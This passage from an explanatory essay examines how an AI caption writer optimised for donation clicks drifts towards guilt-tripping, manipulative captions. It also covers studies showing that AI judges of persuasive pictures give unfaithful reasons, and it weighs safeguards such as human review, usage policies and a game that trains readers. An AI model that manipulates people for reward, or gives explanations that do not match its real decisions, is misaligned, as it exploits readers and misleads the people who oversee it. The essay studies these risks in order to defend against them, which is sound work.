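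The penalty can even make caption D more common. Suppose that the charity trains its writer as Meta trained AdLlama, with β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, set to 1, and that the original model wrote the three captions equally often. The best writer under this formula would then produce them in these proportions:

| Penalty (λ) | Caption B | Caption C | Caption D |
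|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Very large | 31% | 0% | 69% |

Stopping the lies therefore raises the share of guilt trips from 44 to 69 per cent. Caption B's share also rises, but by less. The charity needs a further test for caption D and has at least three to choose from.

It could count what a caption implies as well as what it states. Caption D implies that not donating means leaving the woman in the flooded house. If that counts as one unsupported claim, D scores below B for any λ above 0.8. But deciding what a caption implies is difficult. Caption B might suggest that a reader's £10 will go to this family, and if the charity pools its donations, a strict judge would penalise B as well.

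Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to show people their reasons. With that aim and the facts about the flood, a model would probably write something like caption B. The large difference between B and D would be a warning that D was chosen for some other purpose. But two very different captions can both give good reasons, so someone would still have to judge whether the difference matters.

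The charity could also ask readers later whether they stand by their decision. It should first tell donors that the woman was safe and that it had chosen the caption by counting clicks, because otherwise their answers would mean little. If 10 per cent of caption B's donors and 40 per cent of caption D's then wanted their money back, about 30 replies for each caption would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

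Surveying only donors would miss readers who felt guilty and scrolled past, so the charity should also survey people who gave nothing. Donors' answers are also less reliable because some will defend a decision just because they made it. The charity should use the answers to reject captions but not to reward the system in training, because it might learn to make donors feel so proud of themselves that they never question the gift.

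### Can an AI judge be trusted?

Checking thousands of captions by hand is expensive, so companies are likely to use AI judges. However, studies suggest that these judges don't assess persuasive pictures well.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, used the collection by Kim, Han and colleagues in which people had rated how well pictures supported messages such as "Do not smoke". They kept 562 easy cases, where all four raters had given a picture either 8 to 10 points out of 10 or 0 to 2. They then asked four models which pictures were persuasive.

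Precision is the share of pictures a model labeled persuasive that the raters also judged persuasive. Recall is the share of persuasive pictures that the model found, and F1 combines the two. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unpersuasive pictures it called persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 67.3 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 97.2% | 60.7 | 57% |
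| Gemma 3 | 46.3% | 88.8% | 60.9 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.5% | 89.9% | 55.9 | 61% |

GPT-5 correctly judged whether a picture was persuasive about 70 per cent of the time. Calling every picture unpersuasive would have been right 68 per cent of the time, because only about a third were persuasive. All four models tended to judge a picture persuasive just because it showed a relevant object.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Qwen's F1 from 55.9 to 60.3 but lowered Gemma's from 60.9 to 54.9. Warning the models that details such as a person's presence were only clues whose meaning depended on context usually reduced false alarms slightly.

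*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in four smaller models. Before training, the models had precision of 50.1 to 61.4 per cent and recall of 81.1 to 99.8 per cent. One model called a picture persuasive for the message "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found the picture unpersuasive.

The researchers also tested whether the models' stated reasons were faithful, meaning that they matched the picture and the model's actual decision. They used three measures:

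| Measure | What it checks | How the researchers scored it | How well the scoring worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Whether the picture supports the stated reasons | GPT-6 Astra judged | 80.1% balanced accuracy against human judgements |
| Consistency | Whether the verdict follows from the reasons | GPT-5 judged | 99.6% balanced accuracy |
| Sensitivity | Whether the model becomes less confident when the evidence it cited is weakened | Software edited the picture | People judged 74.9% of the edits successful |

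Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reasons, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Groundedness was hard to judge. The researchers first used GPT-5, whose agreement with people was 0.145 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newer model with better instructions and five worked examples reached 0.418. When it disagreed with people, it was usually by rejecting reasons they accepted, which is the safer mistake for a screening tool.

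Lee, Kim and colleagues then trained the models on explanations written by larger models, some of which included evidence both for and against a picture. Balanced accuracy at recognising persuasive pictures rose from 51–65 per cent to 73–76 per cent. On average, 79.3 per cent of the trained models' reasons were grounded, compared with 61.5 per cent for untrained models asked to explain their verdicts, and consistency was about nine points higher. But sensitivity was lower, meaning that the trained models' verdicts depended less on the evidence they cited.

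Neither study tested whether models can detect manipulation, and even a perfect judge of persuasiveness wouldn't detect it, since captions B and D may both persuade people. But the results are a reason to test a judge before relying on its explanations. A charity could give the judge its records and ask about caption C, then change the records to say that the woman is in danger and ask again. If the judge rejects C both times and gives the false claim as its reason, that explanation can't be the real one.

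Even a good judge can miss a manipulative caption when a system writes many. Suppose the judge misses one guilt trip in 20. If the system submits 40 guilt trips and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets through. That caption might then win a click test, so the charity should also check the winner by hand.

### Safeguards outside the training

A human reviewer can notice what a score leaves out, such as whether the woman would object to the words. At one minute per caption, reviewing 40 takes 40 minutes, but reviewing 1,000 takes almost 17 hours. If every reader gets a different caption, nobody can review them all. Reviewers also miss manipulation, and to judge caption D they need to know that the woman is safe and that the caption was chosen based on clicks. Review works best when a system produces few captions and the reviewer has the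 records.

Limiting personalisation makes captions easier to review because there are fewer versions to read. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, since people can have different good reasons for the same choice. But it makes other techniques stronger, for example when a system sends frightening messages to anxious people. A charity could let the system use a donor's past interest in bedding but not signs that the donor gives in to guilt.

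The separation is hard to maintain because a record of clicks can reveal both, so it is safer not to give the system individual click histories. The charity would lose some useful tailoring, though personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two experiments by Caffier and colleagues.

AI developers' rules can restrict what customers do with a model. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services to manipulate people, deceive them or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allowed Claude to appeal to emotion only in ways that are accurate and relevant. That standard permits caption B and rules out caption D, but it concerns how Claude itself influences people. Anthropic judges requests for persuasive writing mainly by the harm the writing might do, so Claude might still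 write caption D for a charity that asked for it.

Such rules are also hard to enforce. A developer that sees only the picture and the request can't tell whether the woman is safe. If its model refused every appeal that might cause guilt, honest charities would lose a useful tool, while others could switch to an open model they run themselves.

Another approach is to prepare readers. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate model answers and choose the replies that will earn the highest reward. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details.

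The experiment had 274 American participants. Some played the game and the others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI that asked them to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. Those who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of doing what the AI wanted (p = 0.045). If the AI would normally persuade half of people, it would persuade about 37 per cent of those who had played the game. The true effect could be much larger or close to zero, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 65 per cent lower odds.

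However, the game reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the honest request for donations. There were some signs that players could tell honest requests from manipulative ones. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the AI that had no good reason to ask for money ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out the people who refused, and everyone knew that no real money would change hands.

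Players scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but the higher scores did not explain why they were harder to persuade. Fan and colleagues did not test how long this resistance lasts or whether it extends to captions, which readers see for a few seconds while thinking about something else. A charity that relied on such training would also be asking every reader to spend 15 minutes learning to resist a caption it could choose not to publish.
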